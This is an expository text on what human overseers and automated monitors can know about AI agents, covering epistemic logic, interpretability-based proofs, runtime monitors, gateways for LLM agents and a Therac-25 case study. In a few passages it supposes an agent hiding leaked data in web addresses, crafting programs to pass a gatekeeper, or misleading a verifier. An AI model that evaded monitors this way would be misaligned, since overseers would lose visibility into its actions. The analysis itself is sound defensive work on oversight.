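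All this is manageable when the procedure is a program with a fixed question and a deadline. It is much harder when the procedure is a person's, because nobody has written it down and the person may check carefully one day and skim the next. An AI monitor built on a language model poses a similar problem, since language models also miss consequences of statements they accept. Algorithmic knowledge is therefore the best fit for oversight by conventional automated checks, but for oversight by people it is only as good as the analyst's account of how they reason.

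Even so, it is often closer to what workplace rules mean. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a programmer who writes that a machine should stop resending a message once it "knows" that the message has arrived. The programmer means that the machine should wait for an acknowledgement, even though it might be able to infer the arrival from something a third machine sent. Similarly, a rule that h must stop the agent on "knowing" of a fault probably means that h must stop it when the alarm goes off.

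### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

For some very small networks, researchers have found sound procedures that are much faster than trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, and their accuracy averaged 99.92 per cent.

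They then studied how the networks do the task and found that a network's attention to a number grows exponentially with the number's size, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up. The network copies the number it attends to most. To turn this into a proof, they showed that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs built from them. The proofs that take the least computation use more of this explanation and assume the worst possible behaviour from every part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover.

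| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to skip most of those as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

These figures show what an overseer with the weights can gain from interpretability. The explanation follows from the weights, so it rules out no worlds and leaves K_h unchanged. But suppose h can perform at most 100 million operations. The explanation then lets h establish that a typical network in the group is at least 95 per cent accurate, which h could not do otherwise, so X_h changes from false to true.

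The bound is valid for any network, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, therefore compare explanations by the bounds they yield. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had overlooked, and their proof runs three times faster than trying every input. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. They could get no useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

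A guarantee of average accuracy does not guarantee safety. A network guaranteed to be 95.3 per cent accurate could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and those could be the inputs on which an agent leaks data.

The method also becomes harder to apply as networks grow. Each simplification introduces a small error, and a proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. Gross and colleagues found that in one part of the network this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. If each of ten layers could double an error, the proof would have to allow for a thousandfold increase, even if the errors mostly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors do not build up.

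Writing the proofs by hand for each network and task is another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations in many layers into a shared set of features. The main tests used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful bounds within single layers, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything.

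### How large a network anyone can check

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a set of tiny networks for researchers to practise on. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They do not yet understand a 432-parameter network trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers, although they can see every weight. ARC's standard for understanding is high: roughly, a calculation from the weights should leave nothing surprising about the network's accuracy. The researchers met this standard for a network with only 10 parameters by dividing the possible inputs into regions and checking each one. They calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper, so this method fails on larger ones.

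Verification tools can handle far larger networks when the question is local, for example whether an image classifier gives the same answer if every pixel changes by at most a tiny amount. Leading tools can settle many such questions for classifiers with millions of parameters. Researchers usually establish what a transformer attends to by examining one input at a time. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate whether such a finding, for instance which words get the most attention, holds for all sufficiently small changes to that input. An overseer could use this method to learn something about infinitely many inputs without running the network on each. But all of them lie close to an input that somebody chose, and the request that makes an agent leak data may be far from it.

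There is also a theoretical reason to expect difficult cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a common type of network, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range violates a simple requirement. Unless P = NP, which is an open question, no algorithm can settle every such case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The result does not show that the hardest cases take exponential time, or that any particular network is hard to check. Likewise, 36 years is how long one crude method would take on the 60-feature agent, and a better method might take a few hours.

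An overseer could also settle for an estimate. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a way to calculate a network's average output from its weights without running the network. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are a simple type of neural network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method was in some cases as accurate as random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events, which would make it very useful to an overseer worried about rare leaks. Sampling a million inputs gives almost no information about an event with a probability of one in 100 million, but with a similar amount of computation this method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30 per cent. However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. ARC expects trained networks to be much harder, because training creates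 structure that the method does not track.

### Programs that no rulebook can certify

With a fixed number of yes/no inputs, h could in principle finish the check. But agents also write programs, and a program can run forever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether such a program may run. The gatekeeper can read all the code and has unlimited time. One rulebook covers permitted programs and another covers forbidden ones, and each verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check.

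Suppose the only rule is that a program must never email customer records. If a program breaks the rule, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program until it does. But no rulebook can certify all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then emails the customer records if M ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops, so a complete rulebook would certify it in exactly those cases. The gatekeeper could then always find out whether M stops by running M and searching for a certificate at the same time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

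Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If the program finds one, it performs the forbidden action, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

Confidentiality is even harder to check. Suppose a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. If one run has published a line and the other has not, the second run may have finished, or it may just be slow. So the gatekeeper cannot confirm every leak, let alone confirm that a program keeps the secret in every case where it does.

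Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "computational, not informational", and an overseer who has the weights faces the same obstruction. By the standard definition of knowledge, someone who has read the code knows whether the program is safe. If programs have a time limit, every rule can be checked, but for some programs any reliable check takes almost as long as the limit. If the agent's programs are allowed to run for an hour, the gatekeeper may need about an hour to approve one.

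The theorem is about the worst case. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are untypical and that someone would normally have to construct them on purpose, though the agent itself might do so if it wanted to get a program past the gatekeeper. Still, a company does not have to run every safe program. The gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes everything the company is obliged to run and nothing it must refuse. For example, a company might accept only programs that use approved operations and contain no open-ended loops, even though this would exclude many harmless ones.

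### What the standard definition is good for

If h's algorithm is sound, X_h φ implies K_h φ. So if K_h φ is false, no sound algorithm working from the same local state will ever return "Yes", however long it runs. K_h is therefore an upper bound on what anyone could work out from h's information, whereas a faster computer or a better algorithm can often turn X_h φ from false to true.

It therefore makes sense to check K_h φ before X_h φ. If K_h φ is false, h needs more information, and analysing the weights for longer would not help. If K_h φ is true but X_h φ is false, more computing power or a better explanation of the network may be enough, or the company can simplify the agent. Cutting its input from 60 yes/no features to 30 would reduce the time to check every case from 36 years to about one second.

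## Automatic checking of knowledge requirements

With four worlds, a person can check a formula about knowledge by going through a table. An agent that works for hours has far too many possible runs to check this way, so the analyst needs a program. A model checker takes a finite description of a system and a formula, and either establishes that the formula is true in every run or returns a run in which it fails. Adding K makes checking harder, because to evaluate K_h φ in one run the program must also consider every other run that looks the same to h.

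### Knowledge over time

Linear temporal logic describes what happens along a single run, using a few extra operators:

- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- ○φ: φ is true at the next step, and ○ᴰφ means that φ is true D steps from now.
- P φ: φ is true now or was true at some earlier step.

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) combine these operators with the knowledge operator K. The system has a finite number of states, and each observer sees a fixed selection of the facts at each step. K_h φ is true at step k of a run if φ is true at step k of every run in which h has made the same observations up to that step.

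This definition assumes that h remembers everything h has seen, which logicians call perfect recall. It also assumes that h notices each step, even when nothing visible happens, so h can tell three silent steps from five. Bollig also describes a version without the second assumption, in which h may lose track of how much time has passed. With perfect recall, if h knows φ now, h will know at every later step that φ was once true. Few people remember this much, but a log that nobody deletes comes close to perfect recall.

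### Faults and secrets

Let φ be a fault that h cannot see directly, such as a leak of private data. The system is diagnosable if h eventually learns of every fault:

G(φ → F K_h P φ)

The P is there because the leak may be over by the time h finds out. To require that h knows within a fixed delay of D steps, we replace F with ○ᴰ:

G(φ → ○ᴰ K_h P φ)

Opacity, written G ¬K_h P φ, is the requirement that an observer h never learns that φ has happened. A company might want this when the observer is an outside contractor, who should never find out that the agent has opened an employee's medical file. The formula still allows the contractor to learn that the agent has not opened the file, and hiding that as well takes a stronger requirement.

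Bollig's examples translate easily into log entries. Suppose the correspondence agent writes one line to h's log at each step, either "ok" or "retry". If there is no leak, every line is "ok", and the line for the step in which a leak occurs is also "ok". Here are three ways the system might behave after a leak:

- System A writes one more "ok" and then "retry" forever. It is diagnosable with a delay of two steps.
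- System B goes on writing "ok" forever. It is not diagnosable, because a run with a leak and a run without one produce the same log. It is also opaque.
- System C writes "ok" any finite number of times and then "retry" forever. It is diagnosable, but not within any fixed delay, because for every D there is a run in which the first "retry" comes later than that.

System C shows why the formula with F is too weak for most purposes, since an overseer who is certain to find out eventually might not find out for ten years.

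Bollig proves that, for a single observer, detecting faults and confirming their absence are equivalent. If h learns of every leak within D steps, then throughout any run without a leak, h knows that none had occurred as of D steps earlier. When D = 0, this is the result proved in the discussion of Article 14, that an overseer who always recognises bad behaviour also always recognises acceptable behaviour.

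The equivalence fails with two observers. In the four-world example, at least one overseer knows when the behaviour is acceptable, but neither knows when it is bad. The reverse can also happen if each leak triggers an alert to either h or s, chosen at random. One of them then always learns of a leak at the next step, but when there has been no leak, neither can rule out that the other has had an alert.

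### Building a monitor

A monitor is a program that reads h's observations as they arrive and reports what follows from them. Bollig's monitor keeps a belief set, which is the set of all states the system could be in. At the start, this set contains only the initial state. For each new observation, the monitor follows every step from a state in the set that would have produced that observation, and the states it reaches become the new belief set.

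System A has four states, which we can call clean, leaking, waiting and retrying. From clean, the system can stay clean or move to leaking. From leaking it moves to waiting, and all these steps write "ok". From waiting it moves to retrying and stays there, writing "retry" each time. For a run with a leak at the second step, the monitor works like this:

| Log so far | States the system could be in | Has there been a leak? |
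|---|---|---|
| Nothing | clean | No |
| ok | clean, leaking | ? |
| ok, ok | clean, leaking, waiting | ? |
| ok, ok, ok | clean, leaking, waiting | ? |
| ok, ok, ok, retry | retrying | Yes |

The monitor answers "yes" if a leak has occurred in every state in the set, "no" if a leak has occurred in none of them, and "?" otherwise. A "retry" can come only from waiting, so it eliminates both clean and leaking. After three "ok" lines the answer is still "?", but h knows that there was no leak in the first step, because such a leak would have produced a "retry" by now.

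System B has only two states, clean and leaked. After the first "ok", the belief set contains both and never changes, so the answer is "?" from then on.

A monitor can also give verdicts on a property of the whole run, such as "the agent never leaks data". The verdict is "true" if h knows that the property holds, "false" if h knows that it does not, and "?" otherwise. The verdict can be "?" even if h sees everything the agent does, because the agent may still leak data later. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes this from uncertainty about a hidden fault in the past. A better log would help with a past fault, since someone with a fuller view could settle whether it occurred, but no log can settle what the agent will do in the future.

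*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* notes that perfect recall in general needs an unbounded number of local states. The monitor needs only a finite number because it discards the log and keeps only the belief set. A system with ten states has at most 1,024 such sets. A person is unlikely to keep track of these sets, but a program can do so and show h the verdict.

Bollig also proves that the fixed-delay formula is true if and only if some detector catches every fault within D steps and never gives a false alarm. If the formula is false, some run with a fault and some run without one give the detector the same input until the D steps have passed. The result applies to any detector that has only h's observations, including one trained by machine learning.

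### Fault detection on spacecraft

A satellite has to detect many of its own faults, because it cannot always wait for help from the ground. An onboard component reads the sensors and raises alarms, and other software responds to them. Bozzano and colleagues developed a language for specifying these components. An engineer names a condition to detect, an alarm and a permitted delay, which can be exactly n steps, at most n steps or any finite number. The specification then has up to three parts:

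- Correctness: if the component raises the alarm, the condition has occurred. This is soundness.
- Completeness: if the condition occurs, the component raises the alarm within the permitted delay. This is adequacy with a delay.
- Maximality: the component raises the alarm as soon as its observations are enough to know that the condition has occurred.

Completeness is often impossible. For example, nobody can tell that a light bulb has burnt out until someone tries to switch it on. Bozzano and colleagues therefore define a weaker requirement, trace diagnosability, under which the component has to raise the alarm only in runs where the observations eventually reveal the fault.

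The running example has two sensors, each with its own battery. If both sensors draw on Battery 2 and Battery 1 discharges anyway, Battery 1 has a leak. The component can notice this only if the system happens to switch both sensors to Battery 2 while Battery 1 is charged, and the component remembers that Battery 1 was charged. In most runs, the component therefore misses the leak. If one sensor fails, the component sees that the two readings differ but can never tell which sensor is wrong, as long as there is at most one fault.

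Thales Alenia Space tried the method on a model of the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a European Mars probe. The model had 11 components, 10 possible faults and 90 bits of variables, which allow about 1.2 × 10²⁷ combinations of values. Software built on the model checker nuXmv used this model to generate a fault detector with only 754 states, and model checking confirmed that the detector was correct. Most faults were not diagnosable in every run, so the weaker requirement was essential. A later project modelled the timing of three faults in the probe's two inertial units and produced a detector with 2,413 states.

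The method suits this task because the knower is a program that tracks every possible state. Logical omniscience causes no trouble, since the software works out the consequences of each observation in advance. For human overseers, the weaker requirement also has a loophole, because a company that showed them nothing would satisfy it, as an empty log never reveals a fault. To close the loophole, the company would have to list separately the faults that h must always be able to detect.

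If a system is not diagnosable, engineers can add sensors. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) mentions work on finding the cheapest set of observations that makes a system diagnosable. Engineers could use the same kind of search to choose which log entries to show an overseer.

### Knowing why, and knowing who knows

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses K to define when a system is explainable to someone. In its example, an applicant and a recruiter each choose a job (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender in every round, and the applicant gets an offer if both choices match. The applicant can see the recruiter's choice afterwards in one version of the system, but never sees it in the other.

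Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT, but the recruiter wants a woman in sales. In the open version, she knows that an application for the sales job would have succeeded. In the closed version, she cannot rule out that the recruiter wanted a woman in accounting, so she knows that some other application would have succeeded but not which one. Similarly, an overseer may know which action will stop a leak, or only that some action will. Finkbeiner and Siber's main requirement uses the stronger kind of knowledge. Whenever there is no offer, there must be a particular alternative that the applicant knows could have led to one.

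The applicant sees the recruiter's choice too late to use it, so she can bring about the same outcomes in both versions, and an auditor who compared only outcomes would find no difference. Explainability in this sense is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs rather than of individual runs. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check such requirements on any finite model. The modeller has to specify which alternative runs count as closest to the actual one, for example those that differ in the fewest choices. They must also decide whose choices an explanation may refer to. If the applicant cannot qualify for accounting and the recruiter wants an accountant, nothing she did differently would have helped, but she can still know that the recruiter's preference was the reason.

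The same formulas would work for an overseer h who wants to know why the agent refused to send a message. If h knows only that some change to the request would have led the agent to send the message, h has to guess which change.

A model checker can also check what one observer knows about another's knowledge. In an example adapted from Bollig, overseer h can see that a scanner has checked a message for private data, and a second observer, s, gets an alert if the scanner finds any. Let x mean that the message contains private data. After the scan, K_h(K_s x ∨ K_s ¬x) is true, which means h knows that s knows whether the message contains private data. Overseer h does not know whether it does, but knows whom to phone to find out. The result assumes that s always sees the alerts. If s might miss an alert, the model also needs runs in which that happens, and the formula is then false.

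### Tools and the cost of checking

MCK, by Peter Gammie and Ron van der Meyden, can check formulas about knowledge with perfect recall, according to Bozzano and colleagues. MCMAS, by Alessio Lomuscio, Hongyang Qu and Franco Raimondi, is an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which presents a program for verifying conversations with language models as they happen, cites MCMAS. To test for diagnosability, analysts can instead use an ordinary model checker if they rewrite the test without K, as a comparison of two copies of the system.

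How hard the check is depends on the formula. This table gives the worst case for observers with perfect recall:

| What to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Diagnosability within a fixed delay | Polynomial time |
| Opacity | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal formulas without K | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal formulas with K, nested to any depth | Possible, but non-elementary |
| Common knowledge, looking only a fixed number of steps ahead | PSPACE-complete |
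| Common knowledge with "until", the operator that defines F and G | Undecidable |

A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Diagnosability is easier to check than opacity. To refute diagnosability, the checker needs one pair of runs that look the same, one with a fault and one without, and a system with 1,000 states has only a million pairs of states to search. To refute opacity, it has to find a log for which every matching run contains the secret event. This requires tracking belief sets, and there could be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

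Nested knowledge operators make checking harder, because the checker may need sets of belief sets, then sets of those, and so on. Ten states have 1,024 possible sets, and those have about 10³⁰⁸ possible sets of sets. "Non-elementary" means that no fixed number of such exponential steps is enough for all formulas. In *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, Laura Bozzelli, Bastien Maubert and Aniello Murano work out the exact complexity, which depends on how the knowledge operators alternate.

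Simple requirements avoid these worst cases. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio study formulas that refer only to the past and present. If a formula is positive, which roughly means that it requires people to know things and never requires them not to, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the system, however deep the nesting. Checking negative formulas takes exponential time.

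A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The result for common knowledge is due to van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov in 1999. Sierra Miranda and Studer cite it when discussing their own logic of strategies. They prove that model checking for their logic is decidable without common knowledge and leave open whether it remains decidable when common knowledge is added. Analysts can still prove particular cases by hand, as with the coordinated attack.

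Checking is also easier if observers are assumed to remember less. Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic* gives algorithms for knowledge and common knowledge under several assumptions about what observers remember. In the simplest case, an observer uses only the current observation. Each observer in a finite system then has only finitely many local states, and common knowledge can be checked by following chains between them.

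### Where a model of an AI agent comes from

Engineers can build a model of a spacecraft from its design, but nobody designs a neural network's behaviour in the same way. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), each state in a model of an LLM agent typically records the task's progress, the agent's memory and the tools it has called. The steps between states are actions, and the basic facts include whether the user has logged in or personal data has been exposed. Some researchers build the model from plans the agent has produced. Others write it in advance and treat the network as an oracle that may choose any available action at any time.

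Writing the model in advance looks more promising for oversight, because ordinary software controls which tools the network can call and what goes into the log. An analyst can read that software without having to predict what the network will do.

Suppose all of the correspondence agent's tool calls pass through a gateway. At each step the network may read private data, send something outside, or do something else, in any order. The model needs only the states 00, 01, 10 and 11, starting from 00. At each step, overseer h's log shows either a read or a blank line. While the log shows only blank lines, h's belief set is {00, 01}. Once a read appears, the set contains 10 and 11, and no later log entry can remove either. So h never learns of a breach, and the system is not diagnosable.

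The engineers then make the gateway block all outgoing data after a read. A model checker still finds a run with bad behaviour, in which the agent sends first and reads afterwards. Once the gateway also blocks reads after anything has gone out, state 11 is unreachable, and h knows at every step that the behaviour is not bad, whatever the network does.

This works because the gateway can recognise a read and a send. It would not work if "bad" meant that an email misleads a customer, because the network chooses the words and the gateway treats honest and misleading emails as the same kind of action. If the log records only that an email was sent, h can never tell whether it was misleading. Showing h the full text would let h distinguish the emails, but the model would still need a definition of "misleading" that a program can apply.

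### Models with too many runs or too few

A model that lets the network do anything the gateway permits almost certainly contains runs that the real agent would never produce. Whether these extra runs matter depends on the claim being checked.

Suppose the model contains every real run and describes the logs correctly. If K_h φ is true in the model at some point of a real run, then φ is true in every run of the model that looks the same to h at that point. These include every real run that looks the same to h, so K_h φ is also true of the real system. This holds if φ is a fact about the run, such as "there has been a leak". It also holds for nested knowledge such as K_h K_s φ and for both diagnosability formulas, because none of them requires anyone to be ignorant of something.

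A claim that someone does not know φ may hold in the model but not for the real agent, because the only run that keeps φ in doubt might be one the real agent never produces. If a diagnosability check fails for this reason, the company may add a log entry it did not need. An opacity check that passes for this reason is more dangerous. For example, if the real agent sends data outside only after reading some, s can infer a read from the traffic log. But a model that allows sending at any time also contains world 01, so the check wrongly certifies that the read stays secret. Bollig similarly warns that checking a model in advance can mislead when the model includes runs that are impossible in reality.

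If the model leaves out real runs, checking it can certify knowledge that h does not have. Suppose an analyst builds a model from 500 recorded tasks, and in none of them did the agent hide data in a web address that it looked up. In the model, an empty traffic log then proves that no data has left the company. The first time the agent hides data in an address, h will see an empty log and wrongly conclude that no data has left. A model based on permissions has the same problem if the analyst forgets a tool or the gateway has a bug.

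Recorded tasks are still good evidence of what overseers cannot know. If two real tasks produced the same log and only one involved a leak, h could not have known about the leak from that log, and adding more runs to the model will not change this.

| | "h knows φ" | "h does not know φ" |
|---|---|---|
| Model contains all real runs, and perhaps others | Carries over | May be false |
| Model contains only real runs, but not all of them | May be false | Carries over |

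An analyst could therefore use a permissions model to show that overseers know a fact, or use recorded tasks to show that they do not know it. A model that both omits real runs and includes impossible ones cannot support either claim.

### Published attempts with language-model agents

Several papers from 2026 apply formal methods to language-model agents. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model translates requirements into formal specifications and extracts the relevant facts, and a deterministic verifier checks the result. The paper presents this as a way to make oversight immune to persuasion, which seems too strong because an agent that misled the model extracting the facts could get a valid proof about the wrong facts. The system also checks only what the agent did, not what a person knows about it.

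*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) comes closer. A language model proposes an action, and a component called the Guard checks it against several conditions, including some about knowledge. The formal model does not include people, but in the wider design a human reviewer handles requests for exceptions and high-impact actions that the formal rules do not cover. The reviewer can authorise a new action or a change to the rules, but approval cannot make a failed condition true, and the action must still pass the Guard.

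In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) derives knowledge operators from a wiring diagram, which shows how the agents in a system pass information to one another. An agent observes whatever arrives on its input wires, and K and the group operators then have their usual definitions. If several workers send their results to a central hub, the hub knows everything that follows from those results, but the workers do not unless the hub reports back to them.

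Banu uses this to estimate how errors spread. If three programming agents each make an error 10 per cent of the time and nobody checks their work, the result is faulty in 27 per cent of cases. If a reviewer at the hub catches half of the errors, the figure falls to 14 per cent. Banu assumes this catch rate, since the diagram shows only what reaches the reviewer.

After an incident, another part of Banu's framework could help reconstruct what information an overseer had, although Banu designed it for AI agents. For each fact, the system records when it was true and when the system received it, and it never overwrites an old entry. If a customer moves on Monday and the system receives the new address on Wednesday, an auditor can see that a letter sent to the old address on Tuesday was consistent with everything on record at the time.

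A human overseer could be another box in such a diagram, with a wire for each log and dashboard, but Banu ascribes knowledge to agents and hubs. No one seems to have published a case of model-checking a human overseer's knowledge about a language-model agent, although a small one could easily have escaped notice. Someone would first have to write down exactly what the gateway permits, what appears on the overseer's screen and what counts as bad. Computing power is probably not the main obstacle, since checking for detection within a fixed delay takes little computation for a model with a few thousand states.

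## A reconstructed accident: the Therac-25 operator

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, used epistemic logic to work out by hand what the operator of the Therac-25 could know. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Its operator corresponds to overseer h, and the machine corresponds to the agent.

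### The overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines in the United States and Canada gave six people massive radiation overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. They learned most about the two at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the centre for his ninth treatment. The operator, who had become a fast typist, entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen. When it showed "beam ready", she turned the beam on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units, although she had asked for 202. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and it stopped again.

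The patient was alone in a shielded room, with the video monitor unplugged and the audio monitor broken. When the operator pressed the key, she therefore did not know that he had felt a burning shock and was getting up to find help. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

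The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and found that it depended on how fast she edited. Once the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the software began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It checked for edits only at the start of that period. If the operator finished an edit within the eight seconds, the screen showed the new mode but the beam could keep its old settings. Another part of the software responded to the edit and moved a turntable that held the equipment for each mode. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a filter on the turntable absorbs much of the beam. After a fast edit, the machine could produce the stronger beam with no filter in its path.

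Moses and Shamo simplify this to a machine that shows the new data but treats the patient according to the old data. Their model covers only the fault behind the Tyler accidents. Leveson and Turner trace the January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, to a different software fault, and they could not establish which faults caused the other three accidents.

### Bounded knowledge

The standard definition would credit the operator with every consequence of what she sees. Moses and Shamo therefore define bounded knowledge, written K̂_h φ, which has three tiers:

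- Explicit knowledge is what h reads from the display. A function f takes h's local state l and returns a set of basic facts, or their negations.
- Automatic knowledge adds conclusions that take no effort, such as which of two numbers on the screen is larger. Let A(l) be the set of everything in f(l) together with these conclusions.
- Deductions come from a fixed list D of rules, which represents h's training and experience. Each rule has the form "if p₁, …, p_k, then h knows φ". h applies the rules to A(l) once, and cannot use the conclusions as premises for further rules.

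When h's local state is l, K̂_h φ is true if φ is in A(l) or if D contains a rule for φ whose premises are all in A(l). The definition doesn't require φ to be true, so it can also describe an operator misled by the display.

Moses and Shamo give the example of a pilot about to land whose instruments show that the flaps are not fully extended and the landing gear is up. The pilot sees at once that the aircraft is not ready to land, and applies a rule from training, which is to climb away and try again. Suppose another rule is to tell air traffic control when abandoning a landing. In this model the pilot does not apply the second rule, because its premise is itself a deduction. The modeller could add a rule that leads directly from the instruments to the radio call, so what the pilot knows depends heavily on how the modeller writes the list of rules.

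### Soundness and adequacy

Moses and Shamo set two requirements for an operator's knowledge:

- Soundness: at every point of every run, everything in A(l) is true, and for every rule in D, φ is true whenever p₁, …, p_k are all true.
- Adequacy: bad → K̂_h bad is true at every point of every run.

A faulty warning light can violate soundness. If the light for low brake fluid is broken, a driver may conclude from the unlit light that there is enough fluid. To illustrate a failure of adequacy, Moses and Shamo imagine a designer who saves money by fitting an aircraft with a single "wheels up" light. When the light is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving, so the pilot cannot tell whether it is safe to land.

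Each requirement is easy to meet alone. An operator who always believes that the machine is misbehaving satisfies adequacy, and one who never concludes anything satisfies soundness. Moses and Shamo therefore count an operator's knowledge as satisfactory only if it meets both. (Their formal definition of adequacy includes soundness.)

### Why training cannot replace missing information

Their main theorem is that if h's bounded knowledge is sound, K̂_h φ implies K_h φ. To prove it, suppose that h boundedly knows φ at some point, where h's local state is l. Now take any point that h cannot distinguish from this one. The local state there is also l, so A(l) is the same. There are two cases:

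- φ is in A(l). By soundness, everything in A(l) is true at the other point, so φ is true there.
- φ comes from a rule whose premises are in A(l). By soundness, the premises are true at the other point, and φ is true whenever they are. So φ is true there as well.

Since φ is true at every point that h cannot distinguish from the actual one, K_h φ is true.

The contrapositive is more useful to a designer. If K_h φ is false, then K̂_h φ is false for every operator whose bounded knowledge is sound. If a bad state and an acceptable state give h the same local state, then K_h bad is false in the bad state. An operator who concludes there that the behaviour is bad will wrongly conclude the same in the acceptable state, and one who does not will miss the bad state. Better manuals and more experience change only the automatic conclusions and the rules in D, so they cannot make h's knowledge both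 sound and adequate.

The impossibility result does not depend on the limit of one round of deductions, or on whether Moses and Shamo have described human reasoning correctly, because K_h is an upper bound on what any sound reasoning can establish.

### Two runs of the Therac-25

In the model, the machine's behaviour is bad if h has changed the data, the machine has not processed the change, and treatment is under way. (Moses and Shamo's formula omits the first condition, which would make every treatment without an edit bad, but their description in words includes it.) They compare two runs:

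| | Run r | Run r′ |
|---|---|---|
| h changes the data | Yes | Yes |
| Machine processes the change | Yes | No |
| Screen before treatment | New data, ready | New data, ready |
| Screen when treatment starts | New data, treating | New data, treating |
| Behaviour during treatment | Acceptable | Bad |

During treatment in r′, h cannot rule out r, so K_h bad is false. By the contrapositive, no operator of this machine can have knowledge that is both sound and adequate. If h believes what the screen shows, soundness already fails before treatment, because in r′ the screen shows that the machine is ready when it is not.

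Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle implies that if h may start treatment only when the machine has processed the latest data, h must know that it has done so. With this screen, h can never know that after an edit, so h can obey the rule only by never treating a patient on edited data. The manufacturer's emergency instructions of April 1986 had this effect. Leveson and Turner reproduce the letter, which told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key, tape over the switch contacts, and re-enter the whole prescription after any mistake.

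Whether the two runs look the same to the operator depends on what her local state includes. In the formal model, the acceptable run takes more steps than the bad one, so an operator with a clock and a good memory might tell them apart. In the real machine, the difference could be a matter of seconds, since the software did catch edits made early enough. An operator who knew about the eight seconds could have timed her own typing. Training can therefore help only if it leads operators to collect new information.

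The model also stops when treatment starts, so it omits the "Malfunction 54" message that appeared moments later and would have let the operator distinguish r′ from r. But a technician later testified that the message meant a dose that was either too high or too low, and the screen showed a low dose because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. If a real underdose could produce the same screen, the operator still could not have known there had been an overdose. She also testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. A rule in D based on that lesson would be unsound.

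### Changing the display or the machine

Moses and Shamo propose a ready signal that turns off as soon as h edits the data and turns back on only when the machine has processed the edit. The two runs now look different. We can add the rule "if the data has changed, the ready signal is off and the machine is treating, then the behaviour is bad". The rule is sound if the signal is accurate. It also makes h's knowledge adequate, because all three premises are on the screen whenever the behaviour is bad in the model's sense.

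Making the signal accurate is the hard part. At Tyler, the software routine that set the beam had already finished and did not register the edit. A signal from that routine would have shown "ready" in both runs. An accurate signal has to come from something that compares the machine's actual settings with the prescription. Leveson and Turner similarly write that operators cannot be responsible for checking the software without "some means of detecting errors".

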